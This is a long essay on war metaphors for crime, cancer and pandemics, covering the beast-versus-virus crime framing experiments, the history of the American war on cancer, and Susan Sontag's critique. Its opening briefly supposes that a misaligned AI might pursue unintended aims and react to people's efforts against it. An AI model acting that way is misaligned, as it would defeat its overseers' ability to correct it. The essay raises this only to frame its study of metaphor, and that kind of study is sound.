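# War metaphors for disease, drugs and pandemics, and their lessons for describing AI risk as a fight

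## What a war metaphor is and how its effects are tested

A war metaphor uses the language of war, such as enemy, battle, front line or victory, to describe something other than armed conflict. Governments, charities and patients have long used such metaphors for cancer, drugs, epidemics and climate change. American presidents declared war on poverty in 1964, on crime in 1965 and on both drugs and cancer in 1971, and in early 2020 the leaders of China, France, Britain and the United States used war language for the new coronavirus. *Does the COVID-19 war metaphor influence reasoning?* (Panzeri, Di Paola and Domaneschi, 2021) lists these cases and cites a finding that war or battle metaphors appeared in 15% of articles in three news magazines over the twenty years to 2000.

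Most targets of these war metaphors, such as tumours and viruses, are non-agent threats, meaning dangers that have no intentions and make no plans. Critics, of whom the essayist Susan Sontag is the best known, have argued that war language harms the people it should help, while its defenders reply that it wins attention and gets people to act. The same argument now extends to misaligned AI, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their makers and users did not intend. Such a system might plan and might react to what people do against it, so talk of a fight could suit it better than it suits a virus, or could mislead in ways the older cases never showed. Judging this requires knowing what ideas a metaphor brings with it and how to test whether it has any effect.

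### The virus as an enemy

The usual starting point is conceptual metaphor theory, which the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson set out in *Metaphors We Live By* (1980). They argue that metaphors let people use what they know about a familiar thing, the source, to understand something abstract or strange, the target. *Communicating telecom fraud risk in anti-telefraud messages* gives the stock example of life as a journey, in which choices are forks in the path and difficulties are obstacles.

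A war metaphor for a pandemic describes the pandemic, its target, in terms of war, its source. The virus corresponds to an enemy, health professionals to an army, the sick and dead to casualties, and the elimination of the virus to victory. These pairs help explain something invisible, but people also apply other things they know about war to the pandemic. These extra beliefs are the metaphor's implications. If nurses are an army, some of them will die, because soldiers do. If the dead are casualties, their deaths are an expected loss in the campaign, and a hospital that ran out of masks looks like a hard-pressed front line instead of a failure of procurement. Citizens become soldiers, who owe obedience. Armies also worry about traitors and foreigners. Panzeri and colleagues collected examples of such fears from the press in several countries, and none of these fears follows from virology.

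The mapping also fails in places. A virus cannot agree to a peace, doctors agreed to treat patients but not to risk their lives as soldiers do, and a hospital should be a safe building. In the definition that researchers cite most often, framing an issue means selecting some aspects of it and making them more salient, which makes other aspects less so. According to *The landslide's conceptualizing economic decline and its framing effect* (2023), a war frame for COVID-19 emphasizes danger and urgency but leaves out the search for the origin of the virus, the recovery phase and the need to keep one's distance. The last omission is odd, because a soldier who stays at home is a deserter, whereas staying at home was most of what governments were asking for in March 2020.

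Every metaphor leaves things out, so omissions alone are a weak objection to the war metaphor. How strongly its implications influence people matters more, and Panzeri and colleagues separate two views of this that writers on the subject tend to conflate. Scholars of rhetoric mostly hold that a metaphor makes certain thoughts and actions easier to reach, with a good deal depending on the audience and the occasion. The stronger view, which Panzeri and colleagues attribute to conceptual metaphor theory, is that structural metaphors determine how people think and act. If the stronger view is right, changing the metaphor should shift most readers most of the time, whereas on the weaker view it should shift only some readers, and the interesting work is to find out which ones.

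### Readers and institutions

Critics of war language usually claim both that it changes what individual readers think and that it changes what institutions do, such as which laws they pass, how they spend money and whom they arrest. These claims need different evidence, and either could be true without the other.

*Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011) begins with institutional examples. In the 1980s, Ronald Reagan declared a war on drugs, with smugglers, dealers and users as the enemy. Longer and harsher sentences came with it, and the American incarceration rate has since more than quadrupled. The paper also retells a case from the criminologist George Kelling, in which a serial rapist attacked 11 girls over 15 months while the police withheld what they knew so they could trap him. Kelling blamed the hunting metaphor, arguing that officers who saw themselves as hunters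 guarded information that might have protected some of the girls if shared.

These examples illustrate the claim well but are weak evidence for it. The word "war" might lead to harsh sentences, but a government that already wants harsh sentences will also use the word, and public fear of rising crime could produce both. Researchers can't randomly assign governments to declare war on a drug or a disease, so the institutional claim has to rest on history: the order of events, the arguments officials gave at the time, and comparisons with places that faced the same problem but talked about it differently. If Kelling was right about his case, it also shows that an institution can act on a metaphor that doesn't move the public, because the metaphor influenced a police department and the opinions of newspaper readers hardly mattered.

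For the claim about readers, a coin toss is possible.

### Crime as a beast, crime as a virus

A framing experiment randomly gives people different wordings of the same facts and compares their answers. Random assignment should make the groups similar in age, politics and temperament, apart from chance differences, so any gap in their answers larger than chance would explain must come from the wording. The best-known framing experiments on metaphor are about crime rather than war, but nearly every later test of war language borrows their design, and the debate over them exposed that design's weak points.

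In the first experiment of a 2011 study, 485 students at Stanford and the University of California, Merced, read a short paragraph about Addison, an invented city. Half read that crime was "a wild beast preying on" the city, and the other half that it was "a virus infecting" the city. One later verb also differed, with crime either lurking in every neighbourhood or plaguing it. The rest was identical, including the figures. Reported crimes rose from 46,177 in 2004 to more than 55,000 in 2007, and murders rose from 330 to over 500. The students then wrote down what Addison should do about crime.

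Thibodeau and Boroditsky had first asked 28 other people to imagine a literal virus or wild beast loose in a city, to find out which answers would fit which metaphor. Those who imagined the beast wanted to hunt it down and then cage or kill it, while those who imagined the virus wanted to find its source, teach people hygiene and stop the spread. For crime, the researchers therefore matched the beast with enforcement (more police, more prisons) and the virus with social reform (schools, jobs, a search for root causes). Two coders who did not know which version each student had read sorted the students' answers into these categories, and split the point when an answer leaned equally both ways.

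Of the students who read about a beast, 74% proposed enforcement, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. When asked to underline the part of the report that had influenced them most, only 15 students, or 3%, chose the metaphor. Most underlined the statistics, which were the same in both versions.

Four follow-up experiments, with participants recruited through Amazon's online marketplace Mechanical Turk, were designed to test how the metaphor worked. In the second experiment, the two versions differed by a single noun ("Crime is a beast ravaging the city of Addison", or "a virus"), and the gap barely changed. Among 253 people, 71% of those who read "beast" proposed enforcement, against 54% of those who read "virus". Many answers amounted to "more police", which could mean arrests or a reassuring presence on the street, so participants had also explained what they thought a police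 officer's job was. When coders used those explanations to sort the ambiguous answers, the shares proposing enforcement fell to 59% for the beast and 37% for the virus.

The third experiment removed the noun from the story. Participants first gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a version in which crime was "ravaging" the city. The two groups answered almost identically, with 64% and 65% favouring enforcement, so having the word in mind was not enough to change the answers. In the fourth, 178 people chose one of four topics to investigate further, and 40% of the beast readers picked policing or prisons, against 22% of the virus readers. The fifth repeated this with the metaphor moved from the first sentence of the report to the last, and the effect disappeared. Thibodeau and Boroditsky conclude that an early metaphor works by organising what comes after it. Readers thinking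 of beasts understand phrases such as "defense systems have weakened" differently from readers thinking of infection.

People asked to invent a solution may write down the first thing that comes to mind, and voters more often choose from a list. For *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), Thibodeau and Boroditsky therefore asked participants to rank four or five ready-made policies. Across three experiments with 939 people, 42% of those who read that crime was a beast put an enforcement policy first, against 31% of those who read that it was a virus. Only 47% of those later tested could recall the metaphor or something close to it, and those who had forgotten it chose in line with it about as often as those who remembered (56% and 54%). Party was a moderator, a trait of the reader that makes an effect larger or smaller. The beast metaphor moved Democrats 12 points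 and Independents 13 points towards enforcement, while Republicans moved 3 points the other way. The three experiments included only 155 Republicans, too few to establish the difference, which became reliable only when the researchers added their 2011 data. They guess that Republicans had already made up their minds about crime.

In the 2013 paper, the overall share of participants choosing enforcement was 19% in one experiment, 76% in the next and 39% in the last. This was partly because the later two included a fifth option, a neighbourhood watch with community outreach, which the researchers counted as enforcement. Adding it raised the enforcement share by 31 points, against about 11 for the metaphor. The researchers acknowledge that some of the 31-point increase came from how they labelled the option. The choice of options, and the label given to one of them, could therefore affect the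 results much more than the metaphor the experiment was meant to test.

### The dispute over the control wording

Each of these experiments compared one metaphor with another, which can show that their effects differ but not which metaphor changed people's views. The beast metaphor may have made people harsher, the virus metaphor may have made them softer, or both may have shifted people in the same direction by different amounts. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) tried to settle this in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* by adding three things to the design.

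The first addition was a control wording, a plain version to compare with the metaphors: "Crime is a problem ravaging the city of Addison." The second was an alternative text that replaced the original's other bodily and military phrases. For example, "in good shape" became "secure", and "defense systems" became "measures to maintain security". If those phrases had been strengthening the metaphor's effect, the effect should shrink without them. The third addition, in two of the four experiments, was a pre-exposure measure. Participants ranked the same five policies for big cities in general before they read about Addison.

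The first experiment ran in Dutch with 253 people and used the real town of Almere. The other three ran in English with American participants. The second had 259 people and the third had 252. The third also dropped the early ranking in case it had primed people. The fourth had 1,026 people because Steen and colleagues had calculated that they would need at least 967 for a four-in-five chance of detecting a small effect, and that their first three experiments had little better than a one-in-four chance.

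They found no effect of the metaphor in any of the four experiments. On a scale from 0 (both of a person's top two choices were reform) to 2 (both were enforcement), the averages in the big experiment were 1.05 when crime was called a beast, 1.09 when it was called a virus and 1.10 when it was simply called a problem. Removing the supporting phrases made no difference either. Reading about crime did move people toward enforcement. In the American experiment with the early ranking, the average rose from 0.75 before the text to 1.15 after it, whichever version people had read.

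*Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015) replies to critics on several points, and its most general reply argues that no wording is neutral enough to serve as a control. In the study, 248 people rated four descriptions of crime on 101-point scales. "Problem" made crime seem less severe (58) than "beast" (80) or "virus" (78) did, and people rated it as far more conventional. "Horrific problem" matched the metaphors on severity (81), but people still rated it as much more conventional. A researcher who replaces "beast" with "problem" therefore changes several things besides the metaphor. Deleting the noun does not help, because that also produces a different text.

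They are right about that, and the same point applies to any comparison of "the war on cancer" with a blander phrase. But it supports their side less than it seems to. A control milder than the metaphors could create a false difference between the control and the metaphors, and Steen and his co-authors found no difference. The original comparison, of beast with virus, needs no control, and it showed no difference in the new data either.

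The reply therefore depends on its other main point, about the neighbourhood watch. In 2011 a panel of 35 people rated this option at 59 on a scale from pure reform (0) to pure enforcement (100), but in 2014 a new panel of 242 people rated it at 37. Thibodeau and Boroditsky suggest that public debate about policing had changed its meaning. They reclassified it as reform, reanalysed the responses of the beast and virus readers of the original text in the fourth Dutch-led experiment, and added 526 new participants. The effect then returned, with 34.0% of beast readers choosing enforcement first, against 29.6% of virus readers.

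The new coding has evidence behind it, and a panel from the same months as the experiments is a better guide than one three years older, but the result depends entirely on that coding. Under the old coding, the same pooled data gave a significant effect in the wrong direction, with virus readers the harsher group. The 4.4-point gap is also fragile. Without adjustment for age, sex or party, chance would often produce a gap that large in a sample of 876 (z is about 1.4). The gap reaches significance only in a statistical model that an automatic procedure selected from many candidates. In that model, a term for men almost exactly cancels the effect of the metaphor, so on the usual reading the shift occurred among the women in the sample. The uncoded choices are also mixed. Virus readers chose the neighbourhood watch much more often (32% against 20%), as predicted. But beast readers chose welfare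 and jobs programmes somewhat more often (24% against 18%), the opposite of what a hunt for a wild animal should suggest, although that difference fell short of the strict threshold the researchers had set.

Their better evidence comes from a second new experiment, which removed the ambiguous option and offered only two choices, street patrols or better schools. Among 521 people, 61.0% of those who read the beast metaphor chose patrols, compared with 53.4% of those who read the virus metaphor. The design is clean, and the difference is in the predicted direction (p = .039).

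### What a comparison can tell

The crime dispute involves three comparisons, each suited to a different question, and later research on war language uses all three.

Comparing two metaphors, such as cancer as a battle and cancer as a journey, can show that the choice between them matters, but not that the battle metaphor does harm, because the journey metaphor might be doing good. This distinction may not matter to someone who must choose one of the two, but it matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to drop the battle metaphor and put nothing in its place.

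Comparing a war metaphor with a plain wording comes closer to answering that second question, but it has a weakness that Thibodeau and Boroditsky identified. If "war" raises more concern than "problem", the cause could be the structure of war, with its enemies and victories, or it could be that "war" sounds graver. A charity might be content with either explanation, but the difference matters for the theory, which is about the metaphor's implications. A sensible study would measure how severe each wording sounds and, where possible, add a control wording of matching severity.

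Researchers can also compare people's opinions before and after reading, which looks like the most natural test but is the easiest to misread. If Steen and his co-authors had tested only the beast version this way, they would have seen a clear move towards enforcement and could have credited it all to the metaphor. The other versions showed that any text about rising crime had the same effect. Thibodeau and Boroditsky also object to early measures because people who have just stated a preference may stick to it for consistency or change it to please the experimenter. That is a fair worry about the first two of the 2014 experiments, but it cannot explain why the other two, which had no early measure, found no effect of the metaphor.

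Their third experiment of 2011 is the closest they have to a baseline. Participants who had only supplied a synonym before reading a text without the metaphor split about evenly between enforcement and reform, once the ambiguous police answers were classified. In the second experiment, 59% of participants who read the beast metaphor chose enforcement, compared with 37% of those who read the virus metaphor. These figures fall on either side of the even split, which suggests that both metaphors influenced readers. But the comparison is between two separate samples, so it lacks the random assignment that framing experiments rely on.

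### How large the effects are

In 2011, Thibodeau and Boroditsky found a gap of 17 or 18 percentage points on most measures between people who read about crime as a beast and people who read about it as a virus. They wrote that the metaphor divided people more than party did, since the gap between Republicans and everyone else was about 8 points. The metaphor gap was 11 points in 2013, and by 2015 they put it at 5 to 7 points, against a party gap of 10 to 20. The decline has several possible causes, because the tasks and samples changed and opinion about crime may have changed too. A decline is also what one would expect if the first published estimate had been too high by chance.

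An independent replication in Germany is consistent with the smaller effect sizes. Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, gave 115 students and graduates a translation of the first Addison text. They found the predicted pattern, with a one-tailed p of .034, but only after excluding the quarter of answers that mixed both kinds of measure equally. When answers were counted as in the original study, the difference was not significant. They had planned their sample for a medium-sized effect, a Cohen's w of 0.3, but the five-option experiments of 2013 had yielded 0.15 and 0.17, and the two-option experiment of 2015 yielded 0.09. A study needs nearly a thousand people to have a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.09, so studies of war language with a hundred or two participants call for caution,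 whether or not they report an effect.

An experiment on a single noun may be a poor guide to the effects of public campaigns. Thibodeau and Boroditsky themselves note that speakers outside the laboratory extend and repeat their metaphors, and that the shifts may be larger. Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019) draw a related distinction in *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, a meta-analysis, which statistically pools earlier experiments. A metaphor can be present in a text as a word or as a whole concept, and they note that previous overviews had mostly counted only words. There is no good reason to assume that an estimate from a test of one word, as in "Crime is a beast", also holds when a government announces a war, appoints a commander and issues daily bulletins of the fallen.

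The crime data only weakly support the idea that using more metaphors increases their effect. The gap was 18 points for the 2011 text with several animal or disease phrases and 17 points for the text with one noun. Steen and his co-authors found that the supporting phrases had no additional effect. But both tests used only one short paragraph, which people with no stake in Addison read once.

*The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017), a systematic review of 109 studies, compared two ways of studying political metaphors. Some scholars analyse political texts and argue for the effects of their metaphors, while others show texts to readers and record the responses. The metaphors in the first group of studies were typically more negative and more extreme, and they more often came from real events. Experimenters have therefore mostly not tested the speeches that alarm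 critics, and neither group's conclusions can simply be applied to the other's material.

The broadest recent survey is *The Psychology of Framing* (Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues, 2024), which Thibodeau co-wrote. It describes the literature on framing as vast and messy, with no single good definition of a frame. It concludes that framing is powerful but that its effects are not inevitable, because people can always reframe an issue for themselves. It also treats most framing effects as a sensible response to messages that communicate different things, which bears on the dispute over "problem". If a speaker calls crime a beast, a listener may reasonably infer that the speaker thinks it is bad, and adjust. The survey reports that war metaphors heighten the sense of urgency around an issue. The crime studies measured policy preferences instead, and either can change without the other.

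## The war on cancer as a campaign, 1936 to today

The American campaign against cancer is a good test of the claim that war language changes what institutions do, because there are ninety years of slogans, budgets and death rates to examine. Supporters of the language credit it with raising money, while critics blame it for how the money was spent. Both usually begin the story with Richard Nixon in 1971, but the campaign began in 1936.

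### An army of clubwomen

In 1936 Marjorie Illig, a trained radiologist who ran public health work for the General Federation of Women's Clubs, proposed that the American Society for the Control of Cancer "wage war on cancer". According to Philanthropy Roundtable, the society had never had more than 2,000 members. Volunteers in Illig's Women's Field Army wore khaki uniforms, and by 1938 the society was ten times its original size. In 1945 it became the American Cancer Society.

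Time's *Medicine: Cancer Army* (1937) described the first big drive, which aimed to collect a dollar each from at least two million women. Clarence Cook Little, the mouse geneticist who directed the society, called it "a war worth waging" and promised "trench warfare with a vengeance against a ruthless killer". He also hoped that a common enemy would unite a country drifting towards hatreds of class, race and creed.

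The Field Army spent its money on lectures, broadcasts and pamphlets that taught women to see a doctor early about an unusual lump, sore or bleeding. Time estimated that cancer would kill 80,000 American women that year, and that 40,000 of them could live if they used existing medicine. Illig had earlier told clubwomen that each had a duty to examine her own body, teach her family and friends, and give ten cents a year, according to Columbia University Press' *How Women Steered Early Cancer Awareness Campaigns*. Hundreds of thousands of people volunteered up to 1945, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia.

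The first large American war on cancer was mostly a campaign for early detection and did not promise a laboratory cure. The psychologist David Hauser gave a common account of the metaphor's origin when he told Cancer Today that many enemy metaphors for cancer became popular during the Cold War, as a way to raise money for research by scientists who expected to find a silver bullet. He may be right about research money, but campaigners in the 1930s were already using the metaphor to promote early detection.

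### The moon, the atom and the word "war"

The campaign that produced the 1971 law had a different model and a different leader, Mary Lasker, a philanthropist who had spent years lobbying for medical research. Rettig (1977), in *Cancer Crusade*, the standard history of the law, names her as the person most responsible for the idea. In her oral history, Lasker described lobbying both parties at once. In the spring of 1969 she went to Ralph Yarborough, a Texas Democrat with influence over health spending in the Senate, and by the autumn she was sending messages to Nixon through his associates. At the turn of the year she half hoped Nixon would hold back, because Yarborough also wanted to appoint a commission.

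Nixon already supported the cause. In March 1969 he had accepted a ceremonial sword from the American Cancer Society. In *Remarks on Accepting the "Sword of Hope" of the American Cancer Society* (Nixon, 1969), he admitted that, like most laymen, he had assumed cancer was incurable and was surprised to learn of one and a half million cures.

In December 1969 the Citizens Committee for the Conquest of Cancer appealed directly to President Nixon in the newspapers. The committee quoted Sidney Farber, a former president of the American Cancer Society, who believed that a cure was close and that the country lacked only the will, money and planning "that went into putting a man on the moon". It asked why America should not conquer cancer by its 200th birthday, less than seven years away. The evidence for this optimism was thin, since by the committee's own count drugs could cure 4 of about 200 types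 of cancer. In the same month the National Collegiate Association for the Conquest of Cancer (1969) asked students to write to the president and Congress asking for a programme on the scale of the moon landing.

Yarborough did talk about war, but he meant the war in Indochina as a competing use of government money, and he did not describe cancer as an enemy army. In December 1970, when his committee heard the report of an expert panel that Lasker had helped to select, he complained that the government had spent $410 per person that year on defence, $125 on the war in Indochina and 89 cents on cancer research. He added that Americans had spent more on ballpoint pens than on cancer research.

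Nixon took up the cause in his State of the Union address on 22 January 1971, quoted by the Nixon Foundation. He asked for an extra $100 million for "an intensive campaign to find a cure for cancer", and wanted the kind of effort "that split the atom and took man to the moon" to go towards "conquering this dread disease". He used the atomic project and the moon landing as examples of a government achieving its goal by gathering scientists and paying them well, though "campaign" and "conquering" sound military and the atom bomb was a weapon.

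The lists of presidential wars compiled by Panzeri and colleagues and others therefore need a correction. The Nixon Library (2023) states that the Nixon administration never called the effort the "War on Cancer" and that the Act did not use the name either. That is hard to prove, though the address is consistent with it. Congress used more warlike language than the president. A House bill of September 1971 was titled the National Cancer Attack Amendments, and a Senate bill was called the Conquest of Cancer Act. Journalists had been writing about "the war on cancer" since at least 1969, and the label remained in use. Nixon eventually adopted it himself. In 1986 he published an article called "The War Against Cancer", in which he noted that cancer killed more Americans each year than had died in action in all of the Second World War.

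### What the Act bought

The Senate passed its bill by 79 votes to 1, and the House passed its own by 350 to 5. Nixon signed the National Cancer Act on 23 December 1971. Rettig stresses that this near-unanimity was odd, because the National Institutes of Health and most biomedical scientists had opposed the legislation. Scientists knew that turning a laboratory finding into a useful treatment was slow and uncertain, while the public and its representatives wanted results.

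In his budget for fiscal 1972, Nixon requested $232 million for the National Cancer Institute, the federal research body Congress had founded in 1937, plus the special $100 million. The Act, in the text the Institute published, authorised $400 million for 1972, $500 million for 1973 and $600 million for 1974. These were only ceilings, and Congress decides actual funding separately, but it came close to them. The Institute's *Historical Budget Information* lists $492 million for 1973 and $551 million for 1974, rising to $872 million by 1978, which was nearly four times the $232 million, or about 2.4 times after adjusting for inflation.

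Much of the increase went to outside researchers. Kalberer and Newell (1979), in *Funding impact of the National Cancer Act and beyond*, found that grants rose from $93 million in fiscal 1970 to more than $416 million in 1978. Under the Act, the Institute's director still sends a yearly estimate of what cancer research needs directly to the president and Congress, as the National Cancer Institute's *Comparison of the Professional Judgment Budget, President's Budget, and Enacted Appropriations* explains.

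### Judging the war by its deaths

Fifteen years after the Act, the biostatistician John Bailar and his colleague Elaine Smith published *Progress against Cancer?* (1986) in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They reported that between 1950 and 1982 survival after diagnosis had improved, but the age-adjusted death rate, which removes the effect of an ageing population, had risen. They considered that rate the best single measure and concluded that the United States was losing the war against cancer. They wanted research to shift from treatment towards prevention.

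Whether the campaign appears to have succeeded depends largely on the measure used. Five-year survival can rise without anyone living longer, because a scan that finds a tumour two years earlier also starts the five-year count two years earlier. Screening also finds slow-growing tumours that would never have killed, and the patients who have them count as survivors. These effects distort death rates much less, but the overall rate combines all cancers, so in those decades the surge in lung cancer from smoking could hide gains against other cancers.

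Bailar returned to the question with Heather Gornik in *Cancer Undefeated* (1997). They found that the cancer death rate in 1994 was 6% higher than in 1970, although it had fallen 1% since 1991. They attributed the recent declines mainly to less smoking and earlier detection, called the effect of new treatments largely disappointing, and again called for a national commitment to prevention.

The small decline that Bailar and Gornik had noticed continued for decades. *Cancer statistics, 2026*, the American Cancer Society's yearly report by Siegel, Kratzer and colleagues (2026), reports that the death rate fell by 34% from 1991 to 2023. Combined with Bailar and Gornik's figures, this puts the 2023 rate roughly 30% below that of 1970, though the estimate is approximate because the two papers adjust for age differently. The rate rose by about 0.5% a year until 1991, fell by 1% a year over the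 next decade and has fallen by 1.5% a year since. Siegel and colleagues also agree with the critics on using death rates to measure progress, because screening and chance findings distort them less than they distort survival rates. The American Cancer Society's *ACS Annual Statistics Report* (2026), written for the press, nevertheless led with five-year survival, which had reached 70%.

Siegel and colleagues estimate that the decline in cancer death rates has averted 4.8 million deaths. They applied the peak death rates, from 1990 for men and 1991 for women, to the population of each later year and subtracted the deaths that occurred. Smoking largely caused the peak, so many of the averted deaths reflect the end of the epidemic it started. Men account for 3.3 million of the 4.8 million because more of them had smoked and their death rate had further to fall.

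### Who gets the credit

Siegel and colleagues name three causes (less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment) but don't estimate each one's share of the total. Goddard and Castle estimated shares for five cancers in a modelling study for the National Cancer Institute, *Estimation of Cancer Deaths Averted From Prevention, Screening, and Treatment Efforts, 1975-2020* (2024). They compared what happened with a simulated country that had made no advances since 1975, and estimated that 5.94 million deaths were averted, 80% of them through prevention and screening.

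| Cancer | Deaths averted, 1975–2020 | Main source of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Lung | 3.45 million | Less smoking (98%) |
| Breast | 1 million | Better treatment (about 75%) |
| Colorectal | 940,000 | Screening, including removal of polyps (79%) |
| Prostate | 360,000 | Screening (56%) |
| Cervical | 160,000 | Screening and removal of precancerous tissue (nearly all) |

The 80% depends heavily on lung cancer. Without it, prevention and screening account for about 55% of the remaining 2.5 million. The choice of cancers also favours prevention, because the study left out the blood cancers, where drugs have done the most. Siegel and colleagues report that five-year survival for chronic myeloid leukaemia rose from 22% in the mid-1970s to 70%, thanks to a new class of drugs. The National Cancer Institute's *In five cancer types, prevention and screening have been major contributors* (2024) acknowledges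 that the five account for less than half of cancer deaths and that the result may not apply to the rest.

Treatment has also improved more in recent years than Bailar and Gornik had reason to expect. Deaths from melanoma, a skin cancer, were flat for two decades, then fell by nearly 6% a year between 2013 and 2017, once doctors had drugs that worked on tumours that had spread. According to a study that Siegel and colleagues cite, longer survival at each stage of disease prevented nearly 174,000 deaths from 2010 to 2019. These gains fit the scientists' 1971 warning that research pays off slowly. Bailar and Gornik's verdict on treatment was fair in 1997 but looks too pessimistic now. Their verdict on prevention still looks right, since the largest single reduction in deaths came from people who stopped smoking or never started.

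None of this shows that the Act caused the decline. La Vecchia, Negri and Carioli (2021), in *Progress in cancer epidemiology*, estimated that the 27 countries of the European Union, where the Act did not apply, avoided 4.96 million cancer deaths between 1989 and 2021. The EU has more people than the United States, so it avoided fewer deaths per head, and European patients also benefit from American research. But the largest part of the European total, 1.68 million deaths, was from stomach cancer, which had been declining for decades as food and living conditions improved.

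### Did the war framing raise the money?

The Field Army is the best evidence that military framing drew support. Membership grew tenfold within about two years of Illig's proposal, and it is at least plausible that volunteers in uniform gave their dollar because of the uniform. But in those years the society also gained access to the existing branches of the General Federation of Women's Clubs, the biggest organisation of women in the country. Membership started below 2,000, so a small fraction of that network could have produced the tenfold rise under almost any slogan.

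The evidence mostly suggests that war talk did not bring in the federal money. Such talk was common from 1936, yet in 1970 Yarborough was still complaining that the government spent only 89 cents per person on cancer. The lobbying changed around 1969. Lasker picked a sympathetic chairman and helped choose a panel, her allies bought space in the newspapers, and a Republican president and ambitious Democrats competed for the credit. The campaigners' argument to Nixon relied on a comparison with the moon landing. Embarrassing comparisons with other spending also helped, and these were older than any war on cancer. In 1928 Senator Matthew Neely of West Virginia told his colleagues that they had voted $10 million against the corn borer and never a dollar specifically for fighting cancer.

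Nobody seems to have assembled the evidence needed to separate the effect of the war language from that of the lobbying. The roll calls don't help, because almost every member voted yes. The citizens' letters and petitions about cancer research in the Nixon Library are more promising. A historian could count how many mentioned war, how many the moon, and how many only a dying relative. If few letter-writers used war language before the bill passed, the phrase can hardly have caused the pressure on Congress. A historian could also compare cancer with heart disease, which killed more Americans and had its own institute from 1948. If heart research grew about as fast in the 1970s with less military talk, the metaphor probably added little. A charity could test the effect on private giving by mailing appeals with and without war language to random halves of its mailing list.

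### Did it tilt the spending towards cure?

Critics of the metaphor have a plausible mechanism. In war one destroys the enemy, so money flows to weapons, and people who quit smoking do not look like soldiers. The Nation's *No, We Don't Need a 'War' on Domestic Issues* argues that war talk makes doctors and patients think of cancer as an invader and limits the treatments they can imagine to killing it with poison or radiation. (Susan Sontag's objection, which came earlier, was about the harm to patients rather than the budget.)

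Some evidence suggests that the campaign favored cures over prevention. Lasker's 1970 panel named smoking as one reason cancer was becoming more common, but it asked for more money to find cures rather than to prevent smoking. Meanwhile, *Covering Cancer?*, from the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society, documents how American magazines promoted cancer research and cigarettes together.

It is harder to blame the word "war" for the tilt towards cure. The Field Army used far more military language than Nixon did and spent its effort on early detection, so the metaphor can serve either purpose. The moon landing comparison is at least as plausible a cause, since a moonshot needs a single dramatic success at the end, which a slow drop in smoking rates cannot provide. Canada, where the American law did not apply, had a similar imbalance. *Progress in site-specific cancer mortality in Canada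 over the last 70 years* describes prevention research there as comparatively under-funded, although prevention and cheap screening had done the most to cut deaths. Drug companies can sell treatments, but nobody makes money when a teenager does not start smoking, so there would be a tilt towards cure under any metaphor.

Money for treatment research was not wasted either. *Cancer statistics, 2026: Charting a course for a national cancer research agenda* (Lara and Hershman, 2026) cites an estimate that publicly funded trials since 1980 have gained patients 14.2 million years of life, at a federal cost of $326 per year gained. That figure is low partly because it includes the government's investment in the trials but not the cost of treating patients afterwards. The paper also reports that federal trials study non-treatment measures more often than industry trials do. One would expect the opposite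 if the government's war on cancer were the main source of the tilt toward treatment.

### Victory

The promise of 1969 was that cancer would be cured by 1976 and join smallpox and polio among the diseases Americans had nearly forgotten. Siegel and colleagues expect 626,140 Americans to die of cancer in 2026, compared with the 330,000 a year that Yarborough cited in 1970. Because the population has grown and aged, the number of deaths can nearly double while the age-adjusted death rate falls. A single victory over cancer was never likely, because it is some 200 diseases with different causes, most of them more common in old age.

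The philosopher James Childress, cited in The Nation, has argued that a metaphorical war should meet the tests of a just war, including a reasonable expectation of success. The war on cancer failed that test when judged by its 1976 target, though it has done fairly well when judged by the death rate. Campaigners have responded by changing what they mean by winning. In January 2026 Rebecca Siegel, who leads the American Cancer Society's yearly report, spoke of a "stunning victory" in turning many cancers "from a death sentence into a chronic disease". Patients with chronic cancer take drugs and have scans for years while the cancer remains in their bodies.

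Joe Biden launched the Cancer Moonshot as vice president in 2016 and revived it as president in 2022. It kept the space programme as its model, but instead of a final cure it aims to cut the cancer death rate by at least half by 2047. Halving the rate would still leave about 300,000 deaths a year in a population of today's size and age.

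## Susan Sontag's case against military language for illness

*Illness as Metaphor* (1978), by the American essayist and novelist Susan Sontag, is the best-known attack on the way people talked about cancer. Sontag argued that the most truthful way to regard illness, and the healthiest way to be ill, is to resist thinking about it in metaphors. She had come through two and a half years of cancer herself, according to the Kirkus review of her later book, *AIDS and Its Metaphors*, but she left her own case out of the 1978 book. Both essays also appeared in The New York Review of Books, the first in three parts early in 1978.

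### Tuberculosis and cancer

Sontag starts by comparing cancer with tuberculosis (TB). She argues that in an age that expects medicine to cure everything, people invent fantasies about a disease that doctors can neither explain nor treat. In the nineteenth century that disease was TB and in the twentieth it was cancer, but the fantasies were very different. Writers described TB as a disease of passion that consumed sensitive people and made them more spiritual as they died. Byron told a friend that he would like to die of it because the ladies would remark on how interesting he looked. Nobody romanticized cancer this way, which people associated with repressed feeling and embarrassing parts of the body.

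Sontag's evidence that cancer carried shame as well as fear is mostly about secrecy. In France and Italy, doctors normally gave the diagnosis to the family and kept it from the patient, and a leading French oncologist told her that fewer than a tenth of his patients knew what they had. The largest cancer hospital in the United States mailed its bills in envelopes that did not show the sender. She contrasts this with heart attacks, which doctors did not hide from patients, even though someone who has had one may be as likely to die within a few years as someone with cancer.

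Sontag also expected the fantasies about cancer to fade, as those about TB had, once medicine understood the disease and could cure more of it. A standard medical textbook of 1881 listed "depressing emotions" among the causes of TB. A year later Robert Koch announced the bacillus that causes it, and the entry had to change in the next edition. The romantic view of TB lasted until doctors had effective drugs, streptomycin from 1944 and isoniazid from 1952.

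### How the patient comes to be at fault

In the 1970s many Americans believed that people who were inhibited, lonely and unable to express anger were prone to cancer. Sontag traces much of this belief to the psychoanalyst Wilhelm Reich, who thought that Freud had developed cancer of the mouth because he had resigned himself to an unhappy marriage. Newspapers reported studies in which two-thirds or three-fifths of several hundred cancer patients said they were depressed or had lost someone close to them.

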